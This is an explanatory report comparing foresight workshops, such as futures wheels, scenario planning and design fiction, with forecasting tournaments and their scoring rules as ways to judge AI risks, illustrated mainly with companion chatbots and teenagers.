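# Foresight workshops and forecasting tournaments as ways of judging AI risks

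## What is the difference between exploring futures and forecasting them?

Researchers and policymakers use both foresight workshops and forecasting tournaments to judge what artificial intelligence (AI) might do to people. Workshops are a form of participatory foresight, in which a group explores several possible futures together, usually without saying how probable any of them is. In a forecasting tournament, people give probabilities for precisely defined events, and the organisers score the forecasts once the outcomes are known. The outputs of the two methods are so different that it is hard to say which works better.

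One worry is that companion chatbots (programs that play a friend, a partner or a fictional character) will leave many teenagers dependent on them, and there is some evidence for this. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025) gathers posts from the forum site Reddit in which teenagers describe talking to bots on the app Character.AI from waking up until late at night, and ask strangers how to stop. Users in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) tied their reliance to stigma, moral conflict and distraction from schoolwork. But people who post about a problem mostly have it, so nobody can tell from their posts how common it is or how it will change.

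A foresight workshop takes a worry about AI and maps what might follow from it. Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia (2026), in *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks*, ran such workshops with 40 young chatbot users, most from non-Western backgrounds, in 11 teams. Each team drew a futures wheel, a diagram with the chatbot in the middle and rings of consequences around it, by repeatedly asking "If this occurs, what happens next?" The teams averaged about 16 or 21 risks each, depending on which list of risks they had read beforehand. One chain on such a wheel might run from a teenager confiding in a chatbot, to fewer evenings with friends, to a school counsellor who no longer hears about trouble at home.

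A workshop can also produce stories and a list of the people a harm would reach. *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* (2026) describes a two-day event where product and safety teams from industry, child-safety charities and academics heard briefings on child development and then worked through scenarios. In *Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks*, Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues (2026) ran futures wheels on a companion chatbot, using language models in place of human participants. One risk on their list was that overreliance on AI support lowers the quality of human care, which could hurt even patients who have never used the chatbot.

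In a tournament, forecasters answer questions such as whether the Pew Research Center will report, in a survey published by 31 December 2028, that at least 20% of US teenagers aged 13 to 17 have used chatbots for emotional support or advice. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) provides a good starting point. It reports Pew's autumn 2025 survey of 1,458 US teenagers, in which 12% had used chatbots this way and 16% had used them for casual conversation. A forecaster might then give a probability of 65%, which anyone can compare with Pew's published results in January 2029.

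Making the worry checkable leaves part of it out. The question doesn't mention dependence, so it counts a teenager who once asked a chatbot for advice the same as one who talks to it all night. The choice of survey also matters a great deal. Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025) reports that 72% of US teenagers use AI for companionship, but the survey defined companions as "digital friends or characters" available at any time and counted general tools like ChatGPT. Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions*, from the organisation behind that survey, adds that about one in three teenage users had taken serious matters to a companion instead of a person. That figure is closer to the original worry and might be a better basis for a question. The threshold needs care too. Pew's margin of error was 3.3 points, so a question set at 15% could resolve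 "yes" even if teenagers' behaviour hadn't changed.

### Plausible and probable

A scenario describes one way the future could unfold, without predicting that it will. A forecast gives the probability that a defined event will happen by a certain date. A failure mode is a specific way in which an AI system, or its use, leads to harm. In one scenario, a company updates its model, a lonely sixteen-year-old finds that her AI companion no longer talks like itself, and she stops going to school. The failure mode is an update that breaks an attachment the product had encouraged. Users in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* described an update that took away the personality they recognised. A forecast about this scenario could be a 30% chance that a named regulator opens an investigation into such a case by 2028.

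Scenario writers generally aim to describe plausible outcomes, while forecasters estimate how probable outcomes are. An outcome is plausible if it could happen, given what people know about how the world works. Its probability is how strongly one should expect it. A particular fifteen-year-old could plausibly leave school over a chatbot, but this is very improbable. When Zhou and colleagues had experts grade risks, they used separate scales for whether a risk could realistically arise from the chatbot's use and how likely it was to occur.

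People may not distinguish plausible futures from probable ones. *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises* (Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a simulated scenario exercise about Britain. Some participants considered further waves of coronavirus, and others considered the housing market. They had to give extreme values for outcomes such as the number of deaths. One group had to keep its extremes "probable", another had to keep them "plausible", and a third had to make them "surprising". The first two groups' values did not differ significantly, and only the third group gave more extreme ones. A follow-up analysis suggested that participants took "probable" and "plausible" to mean much the same thing.

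This finding is awkward for scenario planning, because its defenders say that asking what is plausible frees people from what has happened before. The experiment used individuals in a simulation, and a long workshop with a good facilitator may do better, but the word "plausible" alone evidently doesn't have that effect. Practitioners also mix plausibility with probability. In the standard instructions for the futures wheel (Glenn, 2021, *The Futures Wheel*), the leader asks the group for the "most likely" impacts of each first-ring consequence, while one stricter variant admits an impact only if everybody finds it plausible. *Plausibility and probability in scenario planning*, a survey of how the field has used both terms, argues that planners should stop treating the two as alternatives.

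### Known odds and unlisted outcomes

The quarrel over words reflects a real difference between risk and uncertainty in their strict senses. Risk means that you don't know what will happen but can list the possible outcomes and work out their odds. A roulette player can do this, and a car insurer can do it nearly as well from records of millions of drivers. Uncertainty means that you don't have the full list. Nobody has one for companion chatbots. Five years ago few people would have included grief over a software update, and there is no reason to think the list is complete now. Most of what people call "AI risk" is uncertainty.

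The distinction matters because probabilities must add up to 100% over all the outcomes. If a forecaster leaves one out, the probabilities of the others will be too high, by an unknowable amount. Derbyshire and colleagues use the word "unknowledge" for what people do not know and may not realize they do not know, and argue that a focus on probability draws attention away from it. One old remedy is to add a category called "other". They reasonably reply that people who include this category can still be surprised by what is in it.

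A yes-or-no question spares the forecaster from listing every possible future. Either Pew reports 20% or it doesn't, and the two probabilities always add up to 100%. But the same answer can cover very different futures. If teenagers stopped asking chatbots for comfort and started letting them decide which friends to keep, the survey figure would stay low and the answer would be "no". A forecaster who gave the question 10% would get an excellent score, even though the worry had come true in another way.

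### Where the two families come from

The encyclopedia article *Scenario planning* says most authors trace the method to Herman Kahn, who worked for the US military at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, in the 1950s. Nuclear war had no useful precedents, so Kahn argued that imagined futures could give planners "ersatz experience", a phrase quoted in Axios' *A new science of prediction*. The oil company Royal Dutch Shell took up scenarios for business planning. In the 1970s and 1980s it deliberately left out probabilities, on the grounds that they presuppose a complete list of outcomes, though other schools of scenario planning do assign them. Jerome Glenn invented the futures wheel in 1971 as a graduate student in education. It needs only pen and paper, and it spread through curriculum workshops at the University of Massachusetts and then through consultants. Glenn warns that the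 wheel can obscure when consequences would arrive and how probable each is, and that it is a mistake to read it as a picture of what will happen.

The forecasting tradition began with doubts about experts. The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent years collecting probability judgements from political experts and checking them against events, and published the results in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. The more accurate experts distrusted grand theories and changed their minds more readily. From 2011 IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, paid for tournaments in which teams of researchers competed to get the most accurate forecasts from large groups of volunteers. This work produced the term "superforecaster" for a person selected for a top record of accuracy in earlier tournaments. *How to Predict the Future in Foreign Policy*, a review of over 100 books and articles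 from the foreign policy think tank fp21, reports that specialists in a region did no better on questions about that region, and that people with access to classified information did no better than outsiders. In one study it describes, untrained forecasters did 36% better than random guessing, and forecasters with an hour's training did 41% better.

### Three tests

Foresight workshops and forecasting tournaments should at least produce judgements that match what happens, help people find harms nobody had thought of, and change decisions. Showing that a method achieves each of these aims takes a different kind of evidence.

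Accuracy is judged largely by calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often events occur. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 20% chance, about 20% of them occur. A single forecast rarely shows whether a forecaster is accurate. Someone who gives an event a 65% chance may still have been right if it doesn't happen, since about a third of such events don't. Judging accuracy therefore requires many resolved questions. It also requires a comparison with a simple rule, because a forecaster who gives every question the historical average can be very well calibrated but no help in telling one case from another.

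It is hard to check whether a group has found new failure modes. Novelty ratings are the obvious evidence, but they depend on the rater. Fröhling and colleagues asked experts whether they had heard of a risk before, and acknowledge that the answers vary with how well each expert knows the subject. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, unhealthy over-reliance on the chatbot scored 5 out of 5 for novelty, although the researchers note that earlier literature had documented this harm. Better evidence would include a list of known harms finalized before the session, judges who compare the new ideas with that list without knowing where the ideas came from, and some later sign that the harm is real. Without that later sign, a group could pass the test with ideas that are new but wrong.

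Participants' satisfaction is weak evidence that an exercise influenced decisions, because people enjoy workshops anyway. Stronger evidence is a rule, budget or product that came out differently because of the exercise, ideally with documents showing the link and, better still, a comparison with a similar organisation that did not take part. Influence also doesn't guarantee quality, since a vivid story about an unlikely harm can sway a minister as easily as a good forecast can.

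A method can pass one of these tests and fail another because the tests reward different things. Two specialists, asked by Fröhling and colleagues what was missing from a list about AI toys, raised the risk that children may grieve when a company discontinues a toy they have become attached to. That may be a valuable addition, but it doesn't indicate whether to expect a hundred such children or a million. A panel of forecasters could carefully estimate the number, but only after somebody had raised the risk. Policymakers might still ignore the estimate. fp21 reports that they often ignore predictions, and warns that a more accurate forecast does not necessarily mean a better policy. Scoblic and Tetlock (2021), in *A Better Crystal Ball*, propose combining scenarios and forecasts for similar reasons. They think scenarios are often "too panoramic" to act on, and forecasts give too narrow a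 view.

Workshops are also harder to check for accuracy than tournaments, because most give no probabilities to score. Some ask for likelihood ratings, but these aren't probabilities. The experts in the study by Fröhling and colleagues rated the risks from the simulated futures wheels, on average, as at least "likely" on a five-point scale, and the list for the companion chatbot included "widespread social unrest and instability". No future event could show that these ratings were wrong, because they don't specify a date, an amount of unrest, or a way to establish that chatbots caused it. fp21 found strong evidence for forecasting and little for foresight, and called the gap "a yellow light, not a red one", because people in the foresight field have shown so little interest in evaluating their methods. That seems fair, since workshop organizers have to make a separate effort to collect the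 evidence about accuracy that tournaments generate just by running.

Tournaments are worse than workshops at finding new harms, because someone has to write the questions before anyone can forecast. A forecaster who suspects that software updates will be the real problem has no way to record this unless the organisers invite new questions. If the question writers miss a harm, the forecasters' scores won't reveal the omission.

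## How do futures wheels, scenario workshops and design fiction work?

The leader of a futures wheel session starts by asking the group what necessarily goes with the trend or event in the middle, and the answers form the first ring. The leader then tells the group to forget the item in the middle and think only about what each first-ring consequence would lead to. Those answers form a second ring, and the group can go on to a third. Glenn describes the first pass as quick, with little or no evaluation. Afterwards the group edits the wheel to make it more realistic.

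Forgetting the middle of the wheel matters because people who keep thinking about chatbots will keep coming up with things that chatbots might do. If they think instead about a school where fewer pupils visit the counsellor, they will come up with things that schools might do, which existing lists of AI risks are less likely to include.

The wheel suits small groups with little time. *The Futures Toolkit* (2024), a guide to 12 foresight tools by the UK Government Office for Science (GO-Science), includes it in a one-day exercise for 4 to 16 people, mainly those responsible for the policy under discussion. In *Introduction to the Futures Wheel*, by the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP), teams draw a wheel for each outcome they have already ranked as a priority.

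### A wheel about companion chatbots

The wheel below is an invented example, and its consequences are guesses about what could happen. In the middle, the leader has written, "Most teenagers in our town talk to a companion chatbot every day."

| First round | Second round | Third round |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Teenagers take their worries to the chatbot before they tell anyone else | Fewer pupils visit the school counsellor | The school cuts the counsellor's hours because so few pupils come |
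| The chatbot company holds years of private conversations | Divorcing parents ask courts for the records, to use in custody cases | Teenagers stop telling the chatbot about trouble at home |
| Teenagers get used to company that never takes offence | They give up on friends sooner after a quarrel | Schools start teaching pupils how to make up |

The counsellor's shorter hours are an example of a systemic risk, a harm that spreads through institutions or society beyond the individual user. Even pupils who have never opened the app have less access to the counsellor. The branch also forms a loop, because teenagers who can't get an appointment have one more reason to confide in a chatbot. Glenn considers finding such loops one of the wheel's strengths, and gives the example of new highways that attract drivers, cause congestion and so lead to more highways.

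The first two rows contradict each other, since teenagers tell chatbots more and more in one and learn to keep quiet in the other. Similarly, when the futurist David Snyder drew a wheel with the US National Security Agency about its growing dependence on software, "more control" and "less control" both appeared in the second ring. Glenn thinks such contradictions can be useful because they can point to the issue on which the future depends. Here that issue might be whether teenagers believe their conversations are private, which a researcher could ask them.

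The third row illustrates Glenn's warning that a group may mistake correlation for causation. Teenagers who talk to chatbots a lot may give up on friends sooner because they were already lonely, and nothing in the procedure would reveal that.

The stricter variant of the wheel admits only consequences that everybody in the group finds plausible. The educator Peter Wagschal calls this the "rule of unanimity" and argues that without it, groups reach conclusions too speculative to be very useful. Suppose someone proposes "Fewer pupils visit the school counsellor", and a counsellor in the room objects that chatbots keep telling pupils to talk to an adult and that she is busier than ever. The rule then keeps that consequence off the wheel, along with everything that would have followed from it. She may well be right, but the rule would just as easily remove a harm that only one person in the room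 had ever seen, and a group looking for unlisted harms should keep that one. Writing the disputed consequence down with a question mark seems better to me than a veto, or at least it would discard less.

### Future Ripples

A group that starts a wheel from a blank page will probably fill it with ideas its most confident members already had. In *Reinventing the Wheel*, Epp, Moesgen and colleagues (2022) developed a version called Future Ripples that addresses this. They designed it for teams that invent new technology and revised it over four online workshops, mostly about smart clothing. They recommend running it with groups of four to six people for three to four hours.

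Before the workshop, each participant looks for at least three trends or "weak signals" (early signs of a change that isn't yet a trend) and describes each one on a card with its sources. One participant based a card on a conversation with a teenage son about people who don't want children because they are anxious about the climate. At the workshop, participants present their cards and agree on a "what if" question, which Epp and colleagues call the pebble. The question has to be narrow enough to have direct consequences and broad enough to have wider ones. One group chose "What if people wear clothing designed for online presence?"

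Participants then write down consequences alone for about ten minutes. Each presents the two or three that seem most significant, and the group discusses where they belong and draws lines linking them to the consequences they follow from. The unanimity rule applies here too. Everyone labels their notes as social, technological, economic, environmental, political, legal or ethical, so the group can see which categories it has neglected and focus on them in the next round. After about three rounds, participants vote for the best and worst consequences, place the winners on a grid by likelihood and size of impact, and discuss what to do about them.

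The first workshop used no categories, and discussion drifted too easily towards technology. In the second, the facilitators divided the wheel into seven sectors, but participants ended up thinking about each sector separately. Labels on individual notes worked better. One participant said the labels broadened their thinking because "we normally don't think about legal at all".

In the fourth workshop, a team of materials scientists imagined fabrics that adapt to their surroundings and might have a memory. They also imagined people passing such clothes on to new owners. Together, these ideas meant that a second-hand jacket could leak private information about its previous wearer. Neither idea is alarming by itself, and someone listing the risks of smart fabrics might easily have missed the combination.

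The same workshop shows how much depends on the facilitator. When the scientists seemed stuck after the third ring, a facilitator quickly added a large cluster of notes, which formed separate branches barely connected to the rest. Anyone who saw only the finished diagram would have taken them for the group's own ideas. Epp and colleagues acknowledge this. They also report that the author with the least foresight experience felt low self-esteem in the first workshop and struggled to contribute.

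Their evidence that the method produces "novel, yet plausible" futures is thin. They were the only participants in two of the four workshops, and they relied on their own reflections and those of a handful of outsiders. Assessments by independent judges would have been more convincing. Experiments that count the harms each method identifies, covered in a later section, are a better test.

### Scenario workshops

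A futures wheel traces the consequences of one change. A scenario workshop helps people choose policies when several big things could change at once, and it takes longer. GO-Science suggests 10 to 20 people and several weeks for a project that builds new scenarios and tests policies against them.

The organisers first agree on a question. GO-Science advises them to look 10 or 20 years ahead, or further, and to keep the question broad, because people who ask about the future of the car may miss changes in how people get around. In an invented example, a health ministry worried about companion chatbots might ask, "How will teenagers get emotional support in 2036?"

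Participants then list the drivers, which are the trends and emerging issues that could shape the answer, and place each one on a grid by importance and uncertainty. The number of teenagers in 2036 matters a lot but isn't very uncertain, since they have all been born already, so it goes into every scenario. *Definitions of 12 Essential Futures Tools and the Scenario Planning Framework* defines "critical uncertainties" as the drivers that are both highly impactful and unpredictable.

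In the common version of the method, the group picks two critical uncertainties and takes two opposite outcomes for each. The ministry's group might pick these:

- Companion chatbots run on the servers of a few companies, or they run as free software on teenagers' own phones.
- Teenagers who confide in a chatbot end up talking to other people more, or they end up talking to them less.

Two outcomes for one uncertainty and two for the other give four combinations, and participants write a short story about each:

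- **Referral** (company servers, more talk). Chatbots send teenagers on to counsellors, and waiting lists double.
- **Subscription** (company servers, less talk). A company replaces its model one Tuesday, and a hundred thousand teenagers lose the only one they confided in.
- **Rehearsal** (own phones, more talk). Teenagers practise difficult conversations in private and then have them.
- **Bedroom** (own phones, less talk). No company has any records, and nobody knows how many teenagers are in trouble.

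Once the scenarios are written, the group stress-tests policies by checking whether they would work in each one. GO-Science's facilitation worksheet, *Policy Stress-testing*, sets out a session of nearly two and a half hours, ideally with a separate group for each scenario. The facilitator reminds groups to keep to the logic of their scenario and not to change it to make a policy work better, which is probably tempting, especially for people who wrote the policy. Groups may also propose new policies before they report back and fill in a table together.

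| Policy | Referral | Subscription | Rehearsal | Bedroom |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Companies must check users' ages | Robust | Robust | Will not work | Will not work |
| Companies must give notice before changing a chatbot's personality | Robust | Robust | Redundant | Redundant |
| Schools hire more counsellors | Robust | Modify | Robust | Modify |

On the worksheet, groups sort policies into robust, redundant and in need of modification. GO-Science's blank table, *Policy Stress-testing (Windtunnelling)* (2024), uses "will not work" instead of "redundant". The example needs both labels. If teenagers run the software themselves, age checks will not work because no company is there to carry them out. Company warnings about updates are redundant because the teenagers decide when to update. Hiring counsellors does best overall, but in Subscription and Bedroom the counsellors would have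 to go into classrooms, because the teenagers who need them won't make an appointment. The ministry could reasonably pay for counsellors now and treat age checks as a bet that companies will stay in control.

This is a useful conclusion for a few afternoons' work, but it depends heavily on which two uncertainties the group chose. The four scenarios don't cover every future. None includes a ban on companion chatbots for under-18s, or teenagers losing interest in companions and confiding in the assistant that does their homework. The two uncertainties also need to be fairly independent. If companies earn more when teenagers stay in the app, Referral may be hard to believe, and the group will have tested its policies against only three plausible futures. The table also gives every scenario equal weight, so a failure in a far-fetched future counts as much as one in a likely future.

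The number of scenarios doesn't have to be four. GO-Science itself published five scenarios for AI in 2030 in July 2026, for policymakers to test their plans against. They range from slower progress with less disruption than expected to a take-off in AI progress, according to Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026). Some organisers have participants act out a scenario as a role-play game instead of writing it down.

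GO-Science tells organisers to include as diverse a group as possible and to think about whom a policy affects. But for the project that builds scenarios and tests policies, it lists as participants the people who develop and carry out the policy, plus some outside experts. A ministry could follow that list and plan emotional support for teenagers without inviting any teenagers. GO-Science gives better advice on running the discussion. Groups tend to drift towards utopia or catastrophe, and the facilitator can ask about the downside of a pleasant future or the upside of a horrible one.

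### Design fiction

Scenarios like these describe society broadly. Design fiction gives people one piece of an imagined future to react to, which can be a story or a mock object. *Scenarios in Computing Research*, a review by Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2025), describes a project whose researchers prototyped a stick for sharing smells the way people share photos. For companion chatbots, the object could be a letter from a company telling a fifteen-year-old that her companion will shut down in 30 days. A facilitator would hand it round and ask what she does next, whether her parents should get a copy, and whether she should be able to keep the chatbot. The letter may prompt discussion among people who have little to say about "emotional dependence".

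Participants can also write the fiction themselves. For *Hopeful Failure*, Basoah, Reinecke and colleagues (2026) ran two online workshops where Black Americans wrote stories about AI together. A screening survey drew 172 people, of whom 71 qualified and 10 completed the workshops. All ten were between 18 and 34 and had used tools such as autocorrect or ChatGPT. In an earlier session, they had discussed AI writing tools, including the tools' effect on African American English.

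The lead author, who is also Black American, ran the workshops alone, partly so that participants wouldn't have to explain cultural references. He opened with a tall tale about finding glowing crystals in the Amazon that showed him the future, and asked participants to picture a world where AI exists in harmony with everything else. Each participant had eight minutes to introduce a character and a world on a virtual sticky note, then eight more to write the climax of the next person's story. For the last round, they moved on again and wrote an ending with the opening covered, so they could see only the middle. Nobody could control a whole story, which helped prevent one person from dominating.

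The workshops produced ten stories. In one, a sixteen-year-old called Sandy loses the smartwatch that manages her life and can't leave her bedroom, because the watch set the lock code. In another, a woman's translation glasses can't interpret a stranger's speech, and the stranger storms off. The group then discussed which details had stayed with them, how realistic the stories were and whether they fitted Black Americans' experience. One participant connected the glasses with people who don't understand her dialect. The researchers each looked for themes in the discussions and stories, compared their findings, and invited participants to comment on the interpretation.

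Basoah and colleagues mainly found that participants kept imagining technology that fails, and characters who cope by relying on their own skills and on other people. They present this as striking because they had asked participants to imagine harmony. But the instructions, printed in the paper's appendix, explain much of this, since almost anybody who followed them would have written about AI going wrong and a person putting it right. For the climax, participants were told that the crystal typically "presents an issue or problem" and that AI probably played a significant role in the scene. For the ending, they had to describe how the main character solved the conflict.

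The details, such as accents, lock codes and governments that force people to have brain implants, are better evidence because the instructions didn't mention them. They are specific failure modes, and a participant related the one about accents to their own experience. But the ten stories aren't ten independent observations. The first workshop mostly produced everyday gadgets that break, while the second produced a centaur, a vampire and an all-knowing Eye. Basoah and colleagues like this "communal" quality, but it means that each workshop counts for little more than one opinion when estimating how common a worry is.

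A published story can help people start writing about the future. Krishna and Ianniello (2026), in *Beyond 'The Circle'*, gave six participants extracts from Dave Eggers's novel about an internet company that wants to make everyone's life visible. Four of the six worked in education. They took part in their own time, spending about two hours on an online whiteboard. Each chose a theme, such as privacy or burnout, and a way of reading the text, such as a feminist or postcolonial one. They compared the novel with the present under three headings: the weight of the past, the push of the present and the pull of the future. Then they wrote a poem, a very short story or another brief piece that imagined a different future.

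Krishna and Ianniello sorted the results into five themes, including care, accountability and technology that supports people instead of replacing them. These themes describe what participants value but don't identify a failure mode that an engineer could fix. The starting material also influenced the participants. The researchers chose a dystopian novel because they thought optimistic stories would prompt less criticism, so the participants' conclusion that the novel exaggerates existing trends partly reflects that choice.

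### What researchers use scenarios for

Judging these methods only by the risks they uncover would be a little unfair, because most researchers who use them are after something else. Barnett and colleagues searched the digital library of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main society for computer scientists, for full papers from January 2015 to January 2025 that used scenarios to explore the future of a new technology. They found 59 and sorted them by main purpose:

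- 22 set out to learn what people need and value. One asked older adults how a voice assistant should behave when it gives health information.
- 12 aimed to help marginalised groups imagine their own futures with technology.
- 10 aimed to provoke ethical reflection, for instance by using the television series *Black Mirror* to teach computer science students.
- 10 tried to anticipate threats and risks.
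- 5 explored how people see a novel product, such as a contraceptive microchip.

So only about one paper in six was mainly about finding risks. The share could be higher in other fields, since the review covers a single library and leaves out short papers, where early risk assessments may be more common. Interest is growing, from about two such papers a year in the library up to 2020 to 15 in 2024. AI was the main subject of 21 of the 59 papers, 20 of them published in 2022 or later.

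Barnett and colleagues also graded how much say participants had. In 21 papers, the researchers only consulted them, for example by asking them to rank options or give feedback. In 13, participants could change what the researchers had written. In 17, participants helped to create the scenarios, but the researchers kept more of the power. In 5, participants were central to the process and had authority over the outcome. In one of these projects, Indigenous people in Namibia and Angola walked through their communities and discussed what technology they wanted. The remaining 3 papers involved no participants.

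In 19 of the 21 papers where researchers only consulted people, experts had written all the scenarios. This is a sensible way to find out whether older adults would dislike a particular voice assistant, but a much weaker way to find harms that nobody has listed yet, because participants mostly react to futures the experts have already thought of. Letting participants write the scenarios helps, provided that someone also records what they say along the way. In one reviewed study, filling in "model cards", standard summaries of how an AI model performs, prompted developers to discuss the ethics of their decisions, but they wrote down only the decisions they considered ethical.

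## How does a forecasting tournament produce and score probabilities?

The organisers of a forecasting tournament start by writing questions. Each question needs resolution criteria, a written rule that settles whether the event happened. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a 2011 question about whether Silvio Berlusconi would "resign, lose re-election/confidence vote, or otherwise vacate office" before 1 January 2012. The last phrase prevents arguments about whether his death or flight from Italy would count. A question about whether a regulator will "act" on companion chatbots would similarly need to define "act", since some forecasters would count a stern letter and others only a fine.

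People can misread even a clear question. *Edge Master Class 2015* (Tetlock, 2015) describes one about whether French or Swiss medical teams would find polonium in the remains of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat. Some forecasters with strong views took it to mean "Did Israel kill Arafat?" and answered no. The best forecasters noticed that polonium could have got there in several ways, and gave a higher probability. The investigators did find evidence of polonium.

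Forecasters enter a probability between 0% and 100% on a website. Those who work in teams also share articles, explain their reasons and criticise each other's. Forecasters can change their probability until the question closes, and questions in this tournament stayed open for 102 days on average. The organisers averaged each person's score across both days and questions, so being right early improved a forecaster's score.

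Updating a forecast is often dull work. Another 2011 question asked whether a confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill anyone by the end of the year. The best forecasters started at about 20%, roughly the share of past four-month periods in which this had happened, and lowered their estimates as the weeks passed. On 11 December, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death.

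### Scoring a forecast

A tournament might ask whether a named regulator will open a formal investigation by the end of 2028 into a chatbot company whose update upset teenage users. A teacher might say 10%, a lawyer 30% and a software engineer 60%.

The Brier score is the squared gap between the probability, p, and the outcome, o, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

Brier score = (p − o)²

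The logarithmic score depends on the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever actually happened. Adding a minus sign makes lower scores better, as with the Brier score:

Logarithmic score = −ln(probability given to the actual outcome)

| Forecast | Brier, if it happens | Brier, if it doesn't | Logarithmic, if it happens | Logarithmic, if it doesn't |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Teacher, 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 | 2.30 | 0.11 |
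| Lawyer, 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 | 1.20 | 0.36 |
| Engineer, 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.92 |

The two scores differ most in how they treat confident mistakes. A Brier score on this scale can't go above 1, but a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens gets an infinitely bad logarithmic score, which no later forecasts can offset. Mellers and colleagues used the Brier score and found that their main results also held under the logarithmic one.

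The choice of scoring rule matters more for rare disasters. If a disaster happens, a forecaster who gave it a 1% chance gets a Brier score of 0.98, and one who gave it 0.01% gets 1.00. Their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 9.2. The Brier score therefore gives forecasters little reason to work out whether a risk is one in a hundred or one in ten thousand, although the difference would matter a great deal to a government deciding how much to spend on the risk.

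Researchers publish Brier scores on two scales. Some add the squared gap for "it doesn't happen" to the squared gap for "it happens", which doubles every score on a yes-or-no question. The scale then runs from 0 to 2 instead of 0 to 1, and a forecast of 50% scores 0.5 instead of 0.25. The 2014 paper uses this longer scale. The two scales are easy to mix up, and *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) does so in a worked example that writes out both squares but gives the value of only one.

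On the longer scale, trained teams received an average penalty of 1.44 because of the stabbing, compared with 1.31 for untrained people working alone. The difference was probably due more to bad luck than to training.

### Why honest forecasts score best

A scoring rule is "proper" if forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they believe. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (Neyman, 2024) gives an example of a rule that seems sensible but isn't proper, which is to pay a meteorologist in proportion to the probability she gave to the actual outcome. Under this rule, a forecaster who believes an event has a 30% chance of happening can expect 0.58 if he says 30% (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7), but 0.70 if he says 0%. Anyone who believes the chance is above 50% does best by saying 100%, and anyone who believes it is below 50% does best by saying 0%.

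Squaring the gap removes the temptation. If a forecaster believes p but reports q, the expected Brier score is:

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The forecaster's report cannot change the first part, and the second part is zero only when q equals p. The lawyer expects a score of 0.21 if he reports 30%, 0.25 if he reports 50%, and 0.30 if he reports 0%. The logarithmic score is also proper.

Scoring encourages honest probabilities only if forecasters care about their average score. A prize for first place encourages gambling, because a bold forecaster who gets lucky can beat a careful one. Career incentives can have the same effect. At Tetlock's master class, the political scientist Robert Axelrod pointed out that an analyst who says 100% and is right becomes the person everyone consults, while one who said 95% has merely done fine.

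### Telling likely events from unlikely ones

The Brier score rewards forecasters for distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones, as well as for calibration. Suppose that 30 out of 100 events happen. Ann says 30% every time. Beth says 10% for 50 of the events, of which 5 happen, and 50% for the other 50, of which 25 happen. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only Beth identifies which events are more likely. Her Brier score is 0.17, which is better than Ann's 0.21.

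Statisticians call Beth's ability "resolution", which is unfortunate in a field where questions also resolve. Mellers and colleagues use a standard formula to separate it from calibration:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + variability

Variability depends only on how often the events happen, and here it is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Beth has no calibration error and a resolution of 0.04, so her Brier score is 0.21 + 0 − 0.04 = 0.17. Because variability doesn't depend on skill, people can't fairly compare Brier scores from different sets of questions. The paper's example is that rain is harder to predict in Philadelphia than in Tucson.

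Forecasters in the tournament were generally well calibrated, but their largest errors came when they gave an answer a 100% probability. Those answers were right only about 70% of the time in the first fifth of the period a question was open, and about 90% of the time in the last fifth. Mellers and colleagues attribute the errors to forecasters failing to update their forecasts.

### Combining forecasts

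Organisers usually want one number from the whole crowd. The median of 10%, 30% and 60% is 30%, and the ordinary average is 33%. Another method averages the log-odds, the logarithm of the probability that the event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't:

ln(p / (1 − p))

The teacher's log-odds are −2.20, the lawyer's −0.85 and the engineer's +0.41. Their average is −0.88, which converts back to about 29%.

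The choice of average makes hardly any difference here, but it matters when someone has good reason to give a very low probability. In an example from *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, a monster is hiding under one of three beds. One expert looks under the first bed and another under the second, and neither finds it. Each is now almost sure the monster isn't under the bed they checked, and splits the remaining probability evenly between the other two. The ordinary average gives the third bed about 50%, while the log-odds method gives it about 95%.

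Averages still tend to be too close to 50%. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) describes two causes. First, someone whose true estimate is 98% can err upwards by only two points but downwards by many more, so random errors pull the mean towards 50%. This doesn't affect the median. Second, forecasters keep their estimates closer to 50% because they know they haven't seen all the evidence, although the group as a whole may have seen much more than any one member. This affects the median as well.

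The usual remedy, called extremizing, pushes the combined forecast away from 50%. Doubling the average log-odds in the example gives −1.76, or a probability of about 15%. This improves the group's Brier score from 0.09 to 0.02 if the regulator doesn't investigate, but worsens it from 0.50 to 0.73 if the regulator does.

Whether to push a combined forecast closer to 0% or 100% depends on how much the forecasters' evidence overlaps. Neyman imagines a coin with an unknown bias, where every bias is equally likely. Two people each see it land heads once, so each gives the next toss a two-thirds chance of heads. If they saw the same toss, their combined forecast should also be two-thirds, but if they saw different tosses, it should be 75%, because they have seen two heads between them. Doubling the log-odds would give 80%, which is slightly too high in the second case.

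If the teacher has heard pupils complain, the lawyer knows how busy the regulator is, and the engineer knows what the company plans to change, it makes sense to make the combined forecast more extreme than the average. If all three have only read the same newspaper article, it doesn't. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2017) shows that when forecasters share enough information, the best combined forecast can even be less extreme than the average.

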